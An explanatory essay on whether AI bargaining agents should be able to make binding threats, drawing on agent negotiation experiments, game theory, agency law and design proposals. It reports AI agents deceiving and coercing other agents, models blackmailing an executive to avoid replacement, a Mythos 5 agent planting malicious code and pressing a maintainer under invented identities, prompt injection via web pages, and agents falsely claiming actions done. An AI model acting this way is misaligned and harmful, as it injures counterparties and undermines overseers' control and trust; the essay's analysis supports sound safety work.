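*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM agents could change each other's decisions by persuasion, deception or coercion. In one task, two agents arranged a meeting for their users. When the researchers told the first agent to negotiate fairly, it got its preferred time in only 2.7 per cent of runs. The table shows the results when they told it to persuade, deceive or coerce the other agent instead.

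| Instruction to the first agent | Got its preferred time | Agreed on another time | No meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 28.8% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% |

Agents that tried to coerce the other side almost always got either exactly what they wanted or nothing. Smith and colleagues gave the first agent 1 point for its preferred time, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a bad one or no meeting. Coercion scored at most 0.54 on average, hardly more than the 0.5 an agent would get by settling for an acceptable time in every run. When the talks failed, the user on the other side also went without a meeting.

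The result depended on the opponent. Most of the talks that failed under coercion involved Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise instead of giving in, and the first agent then held out. Across 18 model pairings, the instruction to coerce helped the first agent in nine and hurt it in seven. The coercion runs ended after eight turns instead of twelve, so some of the failed talks might have produced a deal with more turns.

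In three further tasks, an agent needed another agent's approval for a proposal that broke the reviewer's rules. In the coercion runs, Smith and colleagues gave the agent seeking approval tools that could impose costs on the reviewer or put a named person at risk. Instructing the agent to coerce raised the approval rate by 5.7 percentage points, compared with 18.9 for persuasion and 31.2 for deception. Part of each increase may reflect persistence, because agents given these instructions could keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended with the reviewer's first decision.

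Threats seem to have added little to the agents' arguments. Kimi K2.6 threatened the reviewer in 98 per cent of its coercion runs and got approval in 18 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made a threat and got approval just as often. When reviewers rejected a proposal after a threat, they mentioned the coercion in 80 per cent of their messages and said in 77 per cent that it had no bearing on the decision. A seller might yield more easily than these reviewers, who had written rules to apply and no money of their own at stake.

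Agents also differ in whether they will make threats. In the approval tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce in 95 per cent of the runs that called for coercion. A principal who asks for a tough agent may therefore not get one, even if nobody designed the agent to be unable to make threats.

The tools in these tasks let agents carry out their threats but did not require them to. In the coercion runs, the first agent had both the tools and an instruction to use pressure, while in the comparison runs it had neither. The results therefore do not show the separate effects of the tools and the instruction.

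How much a threat achieves also depends on how developers build the agent that receives it. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios in which somebody threatens an agent's principal, for example with a $100 negative advertising campaign unless the principal leaves a market. They tried to make the agent respond in the same way to a threat to burn $100, which would not hurt the principal. Extra training worked well, and so did having the model translate the harmless threat into the harmful one before responding. Instructing the agent worked much less well. These experiments changed the target's response without limiting the threatener's ability to make binding threats.

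### What happens when people can threaten each other?

The classic experiment on people is Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss's *The Effect of Threat upon Interpersonal Bargaining* (1960). Two players each ran an imaginary trucking company and earned 60 cents per trip, minus a cent for every second it took. Their trucks travelled in opposite directions, and the shortest route had a one-lane stretch where one had to wait for the other. Each player also had a private route, but it was so long that they lost at least 10 cents by using it.

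In some pairs, one or both players controlled a gate that could block the other player's truck from the short route. The table shows average earnings in cents over 20 trips.

| Who had a gate | Acme | Bolt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 122 | 81 | 203 |
| Only Acme | −119 | −287 | −406 |
| Both | −407 | −469 | −875 |

When only Acme had a gate, it did better than Bolt but much worse than when neither player had one. Bolt lost less in that case than when both players had gates. These results contradict the theory of the supply negotiation, in which a buyer who acquires a threat always gains and two equally strong threats cancel out. The theory assumes that the parties always reach a deal, but these players often blocked each other.

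Later researchers questioned how far the result applies. Players in the original experiment earned only imaginary money, so they may have cared more about beating the other player than about profit. Philip Gallo repeated the game in 1966 with real money for some pairs, and they did much better than pairs playing for imaginary money.

Closing a gate also does immediate damage, so the experiment did not separate the effect of threatening the other side from the effect of hurting it. In 1966, Robert Shomer, Alice Davis and Harold Kelley gave players separate ways to threaten and to harm each other. They found that the ability to threaten did not reduce earnings, and that some pairs used threats as signals to coordinate taking turns.

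The gates did not let players make binding threats either. A player could threaten to close a gate and then leave it open, or close it and reopen it a few seconds later. The trucking game shows that the power to hurt an opponent can leave the player who has it worse off, at least when little money is at stake, but it did not test what happens when a player can lock in a response and prove that it is locked in.

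Negotiation researchers have since studied when threats succeed. In *Not All Threats Are Created Equal* (2005), Marwan Sinaceur and Margaret Neale found that an implied threat drew larger concessions than an explicit one early in the talks, but the explicit threat worked better later on. In *Hot or Cold* (2011), by Sinaceur, Neale and other colleagues, participants conceded more to threatening messages from a simulated opponent than to angry ones. Vaccaro and Curhan cite a study by Sinaceur and Larissa Tiedens in which anger drew concessions only from people with poor alternatives.

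These findings are a reason to judge an AI agent's threats separately from its tone. An agent can make a threat calmly, and may get better results that way. If so, training an agent to avoid angry language would remove the anger but leave the threats, which are the more effective form of pressure. But participants in these studies had only the opponent's word that it would carry out its threats, so the studies did not test binding threats.

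### How could an experiment isolate binding power?

None of these experiments compared agents that could bind themselves to a harmful response with agents that couldn't, while keeping the model and its instructions the same. The chip-trading experiment in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* comes closest, because the same models played with and without binding contracts. But those contracts committed the players to trades both had accepted, not to hurting each other if they failed to agree.

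The supply negotiation would be a suitable test. Copies of one model would play the buyer and the seller, with the same instructions in every run. If the talks failed, the buyer could move its other orders and the seller could stop supplying spare parts, at the same costs as before. All agents could threaten to do this, but some would also have a lock, a program that takes the step automatically if there is no contract by the deadline and sends the other side a confirmation it can trust.

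The researchers would randomly give the lock to neither side, the buyer, the seller or both. Agents without a lock could do just as much damage, so any difference in results would come from binding power rather than the power to hurt. The gates in the trucking game did not separate the effects of these two powers.

They would then compare average payoffs across all negotiations, including those that failed. If Nash's solution holds, a lock should help when only one side has it, and locks on both sides should cancel out. If the agents behaved more like Deutsch and Krauss's players, giving both sides a lock would leave both worse off.

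Agents might ignore the lock or use it badly, and those that choose to use it might also differ in how well they bargain. The fair comparison is therefore between all agents that had the lock and all that did not. In further runs, the researchers could set the lock themselves to measure the commitment's value apart from the agent's skill in using it. They could also randomly assign each agent a tone and an opening demand, as Vaccaro and Curhan propose, to test whether a polite agent with a lock does better than a harsh one without it.

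The experiment need not be expensive. If the buyer's payoffs had a standard deviation of 20, about 700 negotiations in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 3 in the average payoff. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 for their tournament. But 700 repetitions of one contract would show only how one model handles that contract, so the researchers would need to vary the payoffs and use several models. They would also need some human sellers playing for real money, since people may reject a threat that an LLM would accept, or accept one that an LLM would reject.

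A single round would still not show some of the ways a successful threat can hurt the buyer later. The researchers could have the same pairs negotiate again and check whether sellers who gave in try to recover their losses. They could also let sellers choose which buyer to deal with, and count how often sellers avoid a buyer whose agent has a lock.

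## What is the case for making agents unable to threaten at all?

Several writers have argued for limits on threats, but none of the works below calls for agents that cannot bind themselves to any costly response, whatever its purpose. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how to prevent threats, argues that agents would on average gain if threats became harder to make. Hammond and colleagues want rules on where AI agents may make commitments and what kinds they may make. Gauthier concluded in 1994 that a rational agent cannot sincerely make a one-off threat that it would lose by carrying out, but he accepted some policies of making threats. The case for agents that cannot threaten at all therefore has to combine arguments made for narrower conclusions.

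### What a refused threat costs

In the supply negotiation, a buyer that has bound itself to move its other orders gets 55 if the seller agrees and 15 if the seller refuses. A buyer that has made no threat gets 45. If the seller refuses with probability *f*, the threat gives the buyer 55 − 40*f* on average, which is more than 45 only when *f* is below 25 per cent.

The seller also loses when it refuses, because it gets 5. Each refusal leaves the two sides with a total of 20 instead of 100.

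| | Buyer's average | Seller's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Threat, seller never refuses | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| Threat, seller refuses 10% of the time | 51 | 41 | 92 |
| Threat, seller refuses 25% of the time | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Threat, seller refuses 40% of the time | 39 | 29 | 68 |

At a refusal rate of 10 per cent, the buyer gains 6 from the threat and the seller loses 14. If every buyer in a market makes this threat, a company that buys in half of its negotiations and sells in the other half would lose an average of 4 per negotiation. *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues more generally that extortion destroys value overall, so anyone who doesn't know whether they will mostly make or receive threats should want fewer of them. The essay adds that a party who expects only to make threats has no such reason, and that everyone would rather leave the work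 of preventing threats to others.

These figures assume that talks never fail without a threat. If 10 per cent of such talks fail, leaving the buyer with its outside option of 20, a buyer that makes no threat gets only 42.5 on average, and making the threat gives a better average result until about 31 per cent of sellers refuse.

A competent buyer would also not threaten a seller who is likely to refuse. It could demand less, or threaten only sellers who clearly have more to lose. A power the buyer can leave unused hurts the buyer only if its agent uses the power badly or if sellers avoid agents that have it. It is uncertain whether agents would use it well. The coercive agents that Smith and colleagues tested often got no meeting, but they had not bound themselves to anything.

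The break-even point also depends on what the principal would have without the commitment. The next table shows the same calculation for other commitments from earlier examples.

| Commitment | Gain if it works | Loss if it fails | Pays if it fails less often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the orders unless the seller improves its offer | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Leave unless the buyer gets 60 | 15 | 25 | 37.5% |
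| Sue over a debt of 500 at a cost of 800 | 500 | 300 | 62.5% |
| Retaliate against an attacker | 40 | 10 | 80% |

The first two commitments risk a deal that the buyer could have had without them. The supplier with the unpaid invoice has already lost its 500, and the company under attack would lose 40 if it did nothing, so both have less to lose by making a threat. A buyer with a penalty clause gains by enforcing it, because the buyer collects a deposit of 20 after a breach. The cost of failed threats is therefore a better argument against threats that seek a larger share of a deal than against enforcement or defence. But the table includes only the principal's money, and leaves out the losses that retaliation causes to people who have attacked nobody.

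### Clashing commitments and races to commit first

A threat can also fail because the other side has bound itself not to give in. In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), the economist Vincent Crawford modelled two parties who can each try to commit to a demand before they know how much they would lose by backing down. Each later learns how much it would lose and decides whether to insist. Both may try to commit because each hopes that the other will have to back down. Sometimes neither does, so rational parties can miss a deal that both wanted.

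Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen studied a simpler version in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008), in which an attempt to commit costs very little and succeeds with a fixed probability. In the supply negotiation, the buyer and the seller have 50 to share beyond their outside options. Suppose each can try to bind itself to taking all of it. If only one attempt succeeds, that side gets the 50. If both fail, they split it equally, and if both succeed, there is no deal.

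Apart from its small cost, trying to commit can only help the buyer. If the seller's attempt succeeds, the buyer gets only its outside option whether or not it tried. If the seller's attempt fails, the buyer gets 25 of the 50 without a commitment and all 50 with one. The same is true for the seller, so both try. When each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, they deadlock with probability *q*².

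| Chance that each attempt succeeds | Chance of deadlock | Buyer's average | Seller's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side can commit | 0% | 45 | 55 |
| 50% | 25% | 38.75 | 48.75 |
| 80% | 64% | 29 | 39 |
| 95% | about 90% | about 22 | about 32 |

More reliable commitments make both sides worse off in this model. Better ways of proving what an AI agent will do could therefore hurt the principals who pay for them. If attempts to commit never failed, the model would also allow outcomes in which only one side commits and takes everything.

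An agent could avoid deadlock by first checking whether the other side has already committed itself. But then each side gains by committing first. Hammond and colleagues call this a "commitment race", citing Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2019 essay *The Commitment Races Problem* warned that agents may rush into commitments before thinking through the consequences. The party that commits earliest also knows least about the other side. Suppose the buyer's agent binds itself to insist on 70 before it learns anything about this seller. If the seller's outside option turns out to be 35 instead of 30, the seller will refuse the remaining 30, and the buyer will get 20. If the buyer's agent had waited and divided the gain equally, the buyer would have got 42.5.

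Clashes may become more likely when more parties are involved. Two suppliers might each bind themselves to stop deliveries unless they get all of next year's orders, and the buyer could not satisfy both. *Factors of extortion scenarios* uses the term "threat auction" for extortioners who compete in this way. The essay tentatively suggests that such auctions would not work well, because a victim who faces many threats has more reason to refuse them all.

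If no agent could bind itself, agents could neither deadlock in this way nor race each other to commit. However, one developer cannot bring that about alone. Suppose attempts to commit succeed 80 per cent of the time. If both sides' agents can commit, the buyer gets 29 on average and the seller gets 39. If only the seller's agent can, the buyer gets 25 and the seller gets 75. The total rises by 32, but the seller gets all the benefit and the buyer loses 4. The buyer would therefore have good reason to want a rule that covers everyone, but little reason to buy a restricted agent while sellers use unrestricted ones.

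A penalty clause cannot create this kind of clash, because both parties sign the same document and so cannot be bound to incompatible demands. But a creditor can commit itself to suing while the debtor commits itself to fighting every claim. An attacker can also commit itself to attacking no matter what the defender threatens.

### Mistakes and changed circumstances

An AI agent may be able to make a credible threat only if no person can step in to correct a mistake, as with the retaliating agent that could have no off switch. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Dead Hand, a Soviet system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated.

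Keeping a person in charge does not always prevent a mistake. During the Iraq war in 2003, an American missile-defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Hammond and colleagues recount that the operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

Commercial mistakes would usually cost only money. Suppose the buyer's agent will move the orders if it has no signed contract by noon on Friday. The seller signs at 11:50, but a spam filter holds back the email. The agent moves the orders, which costs the buyer 5 and the seller 25, even though the seller had given in. The parties may also disagree about whether the condition came true. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that organisations whose agents deal with each other agree in advance on what terms such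 as "delivery" and "place order" mean.

Somebody might also cause the mistake on purpose. The rival supplier would gain if the buyer's agent moved the orders, so it has a reason to make the talks appear to have failed. For example, it could plant instructions in a web page that the agent reads. Reid and colleagues cite a study that found 506 attempts of this kind in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. An agent without a binding threat could fall for the same trick, but its principal could stop it or reverse the decision once somebody noticed.

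Other commitments can multiply the damage. If losing the orders makes the seller miss a payment to its own supplier, that supplier's agent may have to stop deliveries, leaving the seller's other customers without goods. Hammond and colleagues warn that commitments by a few agents could spread harm through a network in this way.

Even an agent that reads its condition correctly may have to carry out a threat that no longer makes sense. Suppose the rival doubles its prices after the buyer commits, so that moving the orders would cost the buyer 40 instead of 5. If the buyer has locked the instruction, a refusal will leave it with 20 − 40 = −20.

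A defender of binding threats could reply that the buyer should have used a deposit instead of a lock. With a deposit of 10, the buyer would leave the orders where they are, forfeit the money and end up with 10. A deposit caps what the commitment can cost. It also weakens the threat, but only when the seller thinks moving the orders may have become too expensive.

The buyer could also let an outside party release it from its threat after a genuine mistake, as the company under attack could do with its off switch. If the seller saw a 30 per cent chance of release, the threat would still add 7 to the buyer's share under Nash's solution, instead of 10.

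Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent get its principal's explicit approval before making an irreversible or high-value commitment. This does not weaken the threat, because the principal decides before the seller has to respond and cannot interfere later. Approval can prevent a rash commitment, but it cannot prevent an email from going missing on Friday.

Mistakes are a danger in all four uses, but some are easier to undo than others. If a program wrongly pays out a deposit of 20, the buyer can return it. A supplier can withdraw a lawsuit it brought by mistake, after some expense. A broken business relationship is harder to repair, and nobody can undo the destruction of an innocent company's data.

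### Would it stop extortion?

The same kind of deposit can bind an agent that threatens to sue a landlord at a loss and an agent that threatens to damage a shop. The stranger in the earlier example could have an AI agent threaten 1,000 shops, each with 30 of damage that would cost him 10 to inflict. If 900 shops paid 10 each and the agent attacked the other 100, the stranger would collect 9,000 and spend 1,000, while the shopkeepers would lose 12,000. If the agent could not bind itself, the shopkeepers could ignore it, because each attack would only cost the stranger money.

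Making agents unable to threaten would do little against criminals whose threats are credible anyway. A group that has locked a company's files loses nothing by leaving them locked. The victim mainly doubts that the group will unlock the files after being paid. Hammond and colleagues note that ransomware would work better if the hackers could credibly commit to restoring the data. That commitment is a promise, which an agent unable to make any threats could still make. To stop this kind of extortion, the agent would have to refuse the job itself.

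Making agents unable to threaten at all could also take away a victim's defence. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of Alice, who has a button that would destroy Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself. She demands $1,000 for not pressing it. Suppose Bob is certain to respond by pressing his own button, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. Carrying out her threat would now cost Alice $2,500, so she has much less reason to make it. Bob would lose this protection if he relied on an agent that could not bind itself to retaliate. Alice could still threaten him in person or use an agent without the restriction.

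The essay suggests that retaliation, such as criminal prosecution, may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare. A state can prosecute Alice even if Bob's agent cannot make threats. Losing that private defence would therefore matter most where the police cannot find or reach the extortioner, as with many criminal groups on the internet.

Penalty clauses are harder to use for extortion than the other three uses, because the victim has to sign the contract first. A creditor's power to sue at a loss is easier to misuse, because a collection agency could threaten to sue people who owe nothing. A judge would have to rule against them before they had to pay, but some might pay anyway because defending themselves would cost more.

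### Pressure that nobody asked for

Agents have also put pressure on people without being told to. In simulations Anthropic published in 2025, 16 models each managed a fictional company's email, and the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. The researchers had deliberately left the models hardly any other way to prevent the replacement, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

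In a later case, in July 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and used invented identities to press a real maintainer to approve it. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the maintainer refused, and the agent had internet access and lacked the cyber safeguards that publicly available models have. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

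In both cases, an agent unable to bind itself could have behaved the same way. The executive had no proof that the model would carry out its threat, and the agent in the UK AISI test relied on deception. The cases therefore don't show what making all agents unable to bind themselves would prevent. Restricting the agents' access to email and online accounts would have been a more direct remedy.

The cases are still relevant because they show that a developer cannot assume an agent will use its powers only as its principal intends. A company that discovers an unauthorised threat can normally withdraw it and apologise, but if the agent had locked in the threatened action, the company could not stop it. This is a reason not to let agents make irrevocable commitments on their own authority, even for purposes everyone considers legitimate.

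### Is a fixed limit easier to check than good judgement?

An agent that makes only legitimate threats has to tell creditors from extortioners, usually after hearing only one side of the story. Extortion is also hard to define. *Factors of extortion scenarios* defines it as a threat to leave someone worse off than they would be by default unless they hand something over. The default could be what the threatener would have done if it simply pursued its own interests. The essay acknowledges that, on this definition, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency could count as extortion, although most people benefit from it.

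People who want to misuse an agent can also keep rewording their requests. If an agent recognises extortion 95 per cent of the time, and each new wording gives it a fresh chance to make a mistake, an extortioner would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding within 20 attempts. Rewording will not help if the agent has no means of making a threat binding.

An agent may carry out an action even when it recognises that the action would cause harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed the model in simulated versions of the UK AISI test. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were part of the simulation. They found similar results in models from other developers. Only asking an agent which threats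 are legitimate could therefore be a poor way to predict which threats it will make.

This argument applies to all four uses, because a developer who removes the means of commitment does not have to ask what each threat is for. The developer could ensure that the principal can always overrule the agent, and that the agent can't sign agreements that would penalise its principal for not hurting someone. An inspector could check both points without knowing who owes what to whom.

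But these checks do not quite match the definition of a blanket incapacity. A seller's agent with fixed prices could pass both, although fixed prices are often binding threats. An agent with instructions to bring every claim could also pass both and still build a reputation for suing at a loss. To rule that out, the developer would have to examine how the agent behaves after a refusal and know what each lawsuit costs.

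An agent's inability to threaten is itself a kind of commitment, so the seller would have to verify it as carefully as a threat. The seller would also have to make sure that the buyer won't replace the agent partway through the talks. The buyer could also bind itself to a threat directly and have the agent tell the seller about it.

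## Can the legitimate uses be kept without a general power to threaten?

A human representative can make almost any lawful threat that the client has authorised. Developers could prevent AI agents from making any binding threats, or they could allow only some. The law on people who act for others is a good starting point for deciding which to allow, because it already limits what a representative can commit a client to.

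### When does an agent's threat bind its principal?

Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that under American law, a representative has authority to do what the principal has asked and whatever else the representative reasonably understands the request to include. In their example, an assistant has to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and he chooses a $150 courier over a $75 service. His choice probably binds his employer, who named the goal and left the means open. A principal who grants wide discretion may regret it but is still bound by reasonable uses of it.

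By this test, an agent told to "get the best price you can" could probably tell the seller that the buyer may take its orders elsewhere. It is much less clear that the agent could post a deposit that the buyer will lose unless it moves the orders. Authority matters most for the deposit because the buyer's agreement with the deposit holder makes the threat binding. No seller would ask a court to make the buyer carry out a threat.

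Secret limits on an agent may not protect its principal. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an agent can bind its principal if the principal's own conduct leads others to reasonably believe that the agent may act for it. Desai and Riedl also mention Air Canada, which was held responsible for a price that its customer-service software had promised against the airline's wishes. A buyer who publishes its agent's limits gives sellers less reason to believe that the agent is authorized to exceed them, and also tells sellers which threats to ignore.

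Cheong, Hua and colleagues write in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that when a representative is human, the principal bears the consequences of acts within the representative's authority, including mistakes. Representatives who commit a civil wrong such as fraud are also personally liable to the victim, even if they acted within their authority.

Personal liability gives human negotiators a reason to refuse to make improper threats. An AI agent has no money or reputation of its own to lose, so liability cannot deter it. Cheong and colleagues note that it is often unclear who the principal is, because the model's trainer, its host, the application's developer and the user all shape what the agent does. If an agent makes an improper threat, the user may blame the developer, who may blame the user's prompt. Giving an AI agent the full freedom of a human representative would therefore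 remove one of the safeguards that make this freedom tolerable in people.

### A closed list of permitted commitments

Desai and Riedl suggest controlling agents partly through APIs, the fixed sets of requests that one program accepts from another. If the purchasing system has no request for locking an instruction, the agent can't lock one, even if someone persuades it to try. A developer could use this method to build a closed list of permitted commitments. The list might let a seller's agent deposit up to 20 as security for a delivery, let any agent refuse ransom demands, and let a supplier's agent commit itself to suing over an invoice with a signed delivery note.

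A program can check whether a commitment has one of these forms, so the agent does not have to judge who is in the right. But the same form can serve different purposes. Suppose the list permits penalty clauses. In the earlier example, the buyer's contract with a rival supplier commits it to move its orders if the talks fail. This is an ordinary penalty clause between those two parties, but it also makes the threat against the seller binding. The developer could forbid clauses that depend on the outcome of talks with someone else, but that would also stop the buyer from arranging a backup supplier.

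A list also leaves out whatever its author did not foresee. If customers start asking for a new kind of guarantee, a human salesperson can offer it the same day, while the agent has to wait for an update. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* found that some restricted choices of commitment leave a party worse off than having no power to commit at all, so the developer should test the list in simulated negotiations before the agent uses it.

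### Leaving the signature to someone else

Another design allows every kind of commitment but requires the principal to sign each one. The agent negotiates and drafts the terms, and a third party holds the deposit. This preserves all four uses, but it is slow. At three minutes per check, 1,000 commitments would take the principal 50 hours. That would burden a company that represents thousands of tenants, and people who sign hundreds of documents a day may stop reading them. The delay would hardly stop the stranger who made 8,000 by threatening 1,000 shops, since he would still earn 160 an hour.

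Before accepting a deposit, the holder could also check that everyone whose refusal or breach can trigger the response has signed the terms. It would not need to judge anyone's motives. A seller who wants the sale will sign a clause under which it loses 20 if the goods do not arrive, but no shopkeeper would sign terms that commit a stranger to damaging his shop if he refuses to pay. The check works only if the threatener can't find another holder with laxer rules.

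This rule would keep penalty clauses, and it could also turn many threats to sue into penalty clauses. A customer buying on credit could agree in advance to pay the supplier's legal costs if it doesn't pay the invoice. Suing for 500 at a cost of 800 would then leave the supplier 500 better off instead of 300 worse off, so its threat to sue would be credible without a commitment. The customer must be able to pay, though, and a court may refuse to enforce an excessive sum.

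The rule would prevent a company from using a deposit to commit itself to retaliating against attackers, because attackers will not sign anything. A court can sometimes act instead, as when court orders let Microsoft take over criminals' internet domains.

### Caps and expiry dates

Developers could also cap the deposits that agents may post. A deposit already limits what the principal can lose if its threat becomes too expensive to carry out, and a low cap limits the loss further. Moving its orders normally costs the buyer 5, so a deposit of 6 is enough to bind it to move them.

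A cap on the deposit does less to protect the other side, because it limits what the threatener can lose, not the harm it can do. With a cap of 6, the stranger could not bind himself to damage a shop if doing so would cost him 10. But if he could do 20 of damage at a cost of only 2, a deposit of 3 would bind him, and Nash's solution would give him 9. The same cap would stop a supplier from committing itself to suing at a loss of 300. A cap on the harm to the other side would protect it more directly, but somebody would have to estimate that harm.

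An expiry date protects people from threats they made and have since forgotten. A buyer might bind itself to move its orders to a rival supplier if the seller ever raises its prices, and still be bound two years later when the rival has gone out of business. If the commitment lapses after 30 days, somebody has to reconsider it before renewing it.

A temporary threat can fail if the other side can delay its answer until the threat lapses. Suppose the buyer commits to moving its orders if the seller rejects its demand, but the commitment lapses on Friday evening. The seller can avoid answering until Monday, and will do so if the wait costs it less than the 10 it would lose by giving in. The buyer can prevent this by committing to move its orders if there is no contract by Friday noon, and letting the commitment expire only after that. An attacker can also wait for a deterrent to lapse, so a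 company would have to renew it without a gap.

### Does a human veto make a threat useless?

Suppose the buyer's agent will move the orders at noon on Friday unless the purchasing manager stops it. This veto, like the off switch on an agent built to retaliate, makes the threat worthless if the seller is sure the manager will use it. If the seller instead puts the chance of a veto at *v*, the threat adds 10(1 − *v*) to the buyer's share under Nash's solution.

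| Who can stop the move | Chance of a veto, in the seller's estimate | Threat adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 10 |
| An outside inspector, only after a mistake | 10% | 9 |
| A manager who may want revenge | 50% | 5 |
| A manager who considers only money | 100% | 0 |

A veto does not weaken a threat that the principal would want to carry out anyway. The buyer's manager has no reason to stop the agent from leaving a deal worth 19, collecting a deposit after a breach, or suing when a lawsuit costs 50 and brings in 500. A developer could require human approval for all three. But the seller's manager would want to stop payment of a forfeited deposit, so the escrow holder must be able to pay it without the seller's permission.

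A demand can also remain believable if the person who could relent is hard to reach. Suppose the buyer's agent may accept any share of 55 or more but must refer lower offers to a board that meets once a month. The seller wants to give the buyer 45 and expects the board to accept this, so it can either wait or agree to 55 now. If a month's delay costs the seller 12, it will agree to 55. If the delay costs it only 3, it will wait, and the buyer will get 45 a month late.

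How firm the demand is therefore depends on how much delay costs the seller. If a month's delay costs the seller 12 and somebody has to answer every referred offer within a day, the seller loses only about 0.4 by waiting, so the buyer can gain hardly anything from the agent's lack of authority. A regulator or marketplace could weaken such commitments without forbidding them by setting a maximum response time.

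A board that takes a month to consider an offer may also take a month to stop an agent that has misread an email. The principal could solve this by letting only the board change the terms, and letting an outside party that is always available stop the agent after a genuine mistake.

The law also makes it hard for a principal to give up their veto by instructing the agent to ignore it. Desai and Riedl note that a principal keeps the right to give new instructions and to withdraw the agent's authority. But withdrawing that authority does not recover a deposit the agent has already posted, so the deposit can still bind the principal.

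If an agent can threaten freely and its principal decides later whether to carry out the threats, the agent may make threats that the principal won't support. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence*, models made 285 explicit conditional threats, and the other side de-escalated on the next turn after only 77 of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to act on them, while Claude made 34 and matched its actions more closely to its words. Opposing models considered this when they assessed credibility. Yet they de-escalated after 27 per cent of GPT-5.2's threats and 29 per cent of Claude's, so making empty threats brought little immediate disadvantage.

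### Can agents keep track of their commitments?

All these designs work better if the agent knows which commitments it can make and which are still in force. Two studies of everyday promises suggest that developers should not rely on the agent knowing either.

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, gave models 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder to pay the rent the next morning. In the simplest of five setups, the model had no tools and would not run again until the user wrote, but nothing in its prompt explained this. Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9 per cent of their responses, by promising something they could not do or claiming they had already done it. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4 per cent, although it also judged its own answers. The judging was somewhat too strict on the smaller models, but Tang and colleagues calculate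 that those models' true failure rate was at least 31.5 per cent.

With a scheduling tool, the smaller models failed in 14.8 per cent of responses. Sometimes they promised a reminder and never used the tool to set it. Tang and colleagues tried three remedies, with these changes in percentage points:

| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Refusals of feasible requests with a scheduler |
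|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model what its system can do | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Also instruct it to use the tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and rewrite faulty ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

A bargaining agent could make the same kind of mistake by telling a seller that it has posted a deposit when it hasn't. The principal would then be bluffing without knowing it. The third remedy seems to suit this case best, because a program could block any message about a deposit that does not appear in the escrow holder's records.

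*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify who may cancel a promise. In a typical episode, an agent in a team's group chat promises Alice that it will book a room once the agenda is final. Later, somebody tells it not to. Only Alice, or someone authorised by her or by company policy, may cancel the promise. The researchers ran 1,440 such episodes with each of six models and reported results for 1,080 of them.

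Small and large models made opposite errors. When Alice had cancelled the promise, Qwen3.5-9B still carried it out in 69 per cent of runs. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol never did this, but they dropped the promise in 89 and 83 per cent of runs, respectively, when a colleague without authority told them to. When Alice cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead, five of the six models obeyed the colleague in at least 67 per cent of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8 per cent.

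Wei and colleagues tested promises, which the recipient may cancel. Threats need a different rule because the target must not be able to cancel them. If the buyer's agent drops its threat because the seller tells it to, the threat is worthless. If the agent moves the orders after an authorised release, the buyer loses 5 and the seller loses 25 for nothing. A rival supplier could also try to trigger the move by writing that the deal is off.

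A short written policy on who may cancel a promise raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent, but did not stop the smaller models from carrying out cancelled promises. Letting the agents keep a record of their promises largely prevented this error. In runs where Alice or her delegate had cancelled, Qwen3.5-9B's error rate fell from 67 to 6 per cent. Without the policy, however, the agents also recorded many cancellations by people who had no right to make them. GPT-6 Luna reached 83 per cent accuracy with both the record and the policy, compared with 49 per cent with the policy alone.

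Accuracy of 83 per cent is still far too low for an irrevocable commitment. It would be safer for the escrow holder, or an ordinary program, to keep the record and accept a release only from the people named in the agreement.

### Limits that bind both sides of a marketplace

A principal who accepts limits on its own agent is still exposed to threats from agents without those limits. A marketplace could impose the same limits on all its members by controlling payments, orders and the programs that agents run. It could accept deposits that both parties have signed, offer no way to make retaliation binding, and cancel deals that a member obtained through a binding threat set up outside the marketplace.

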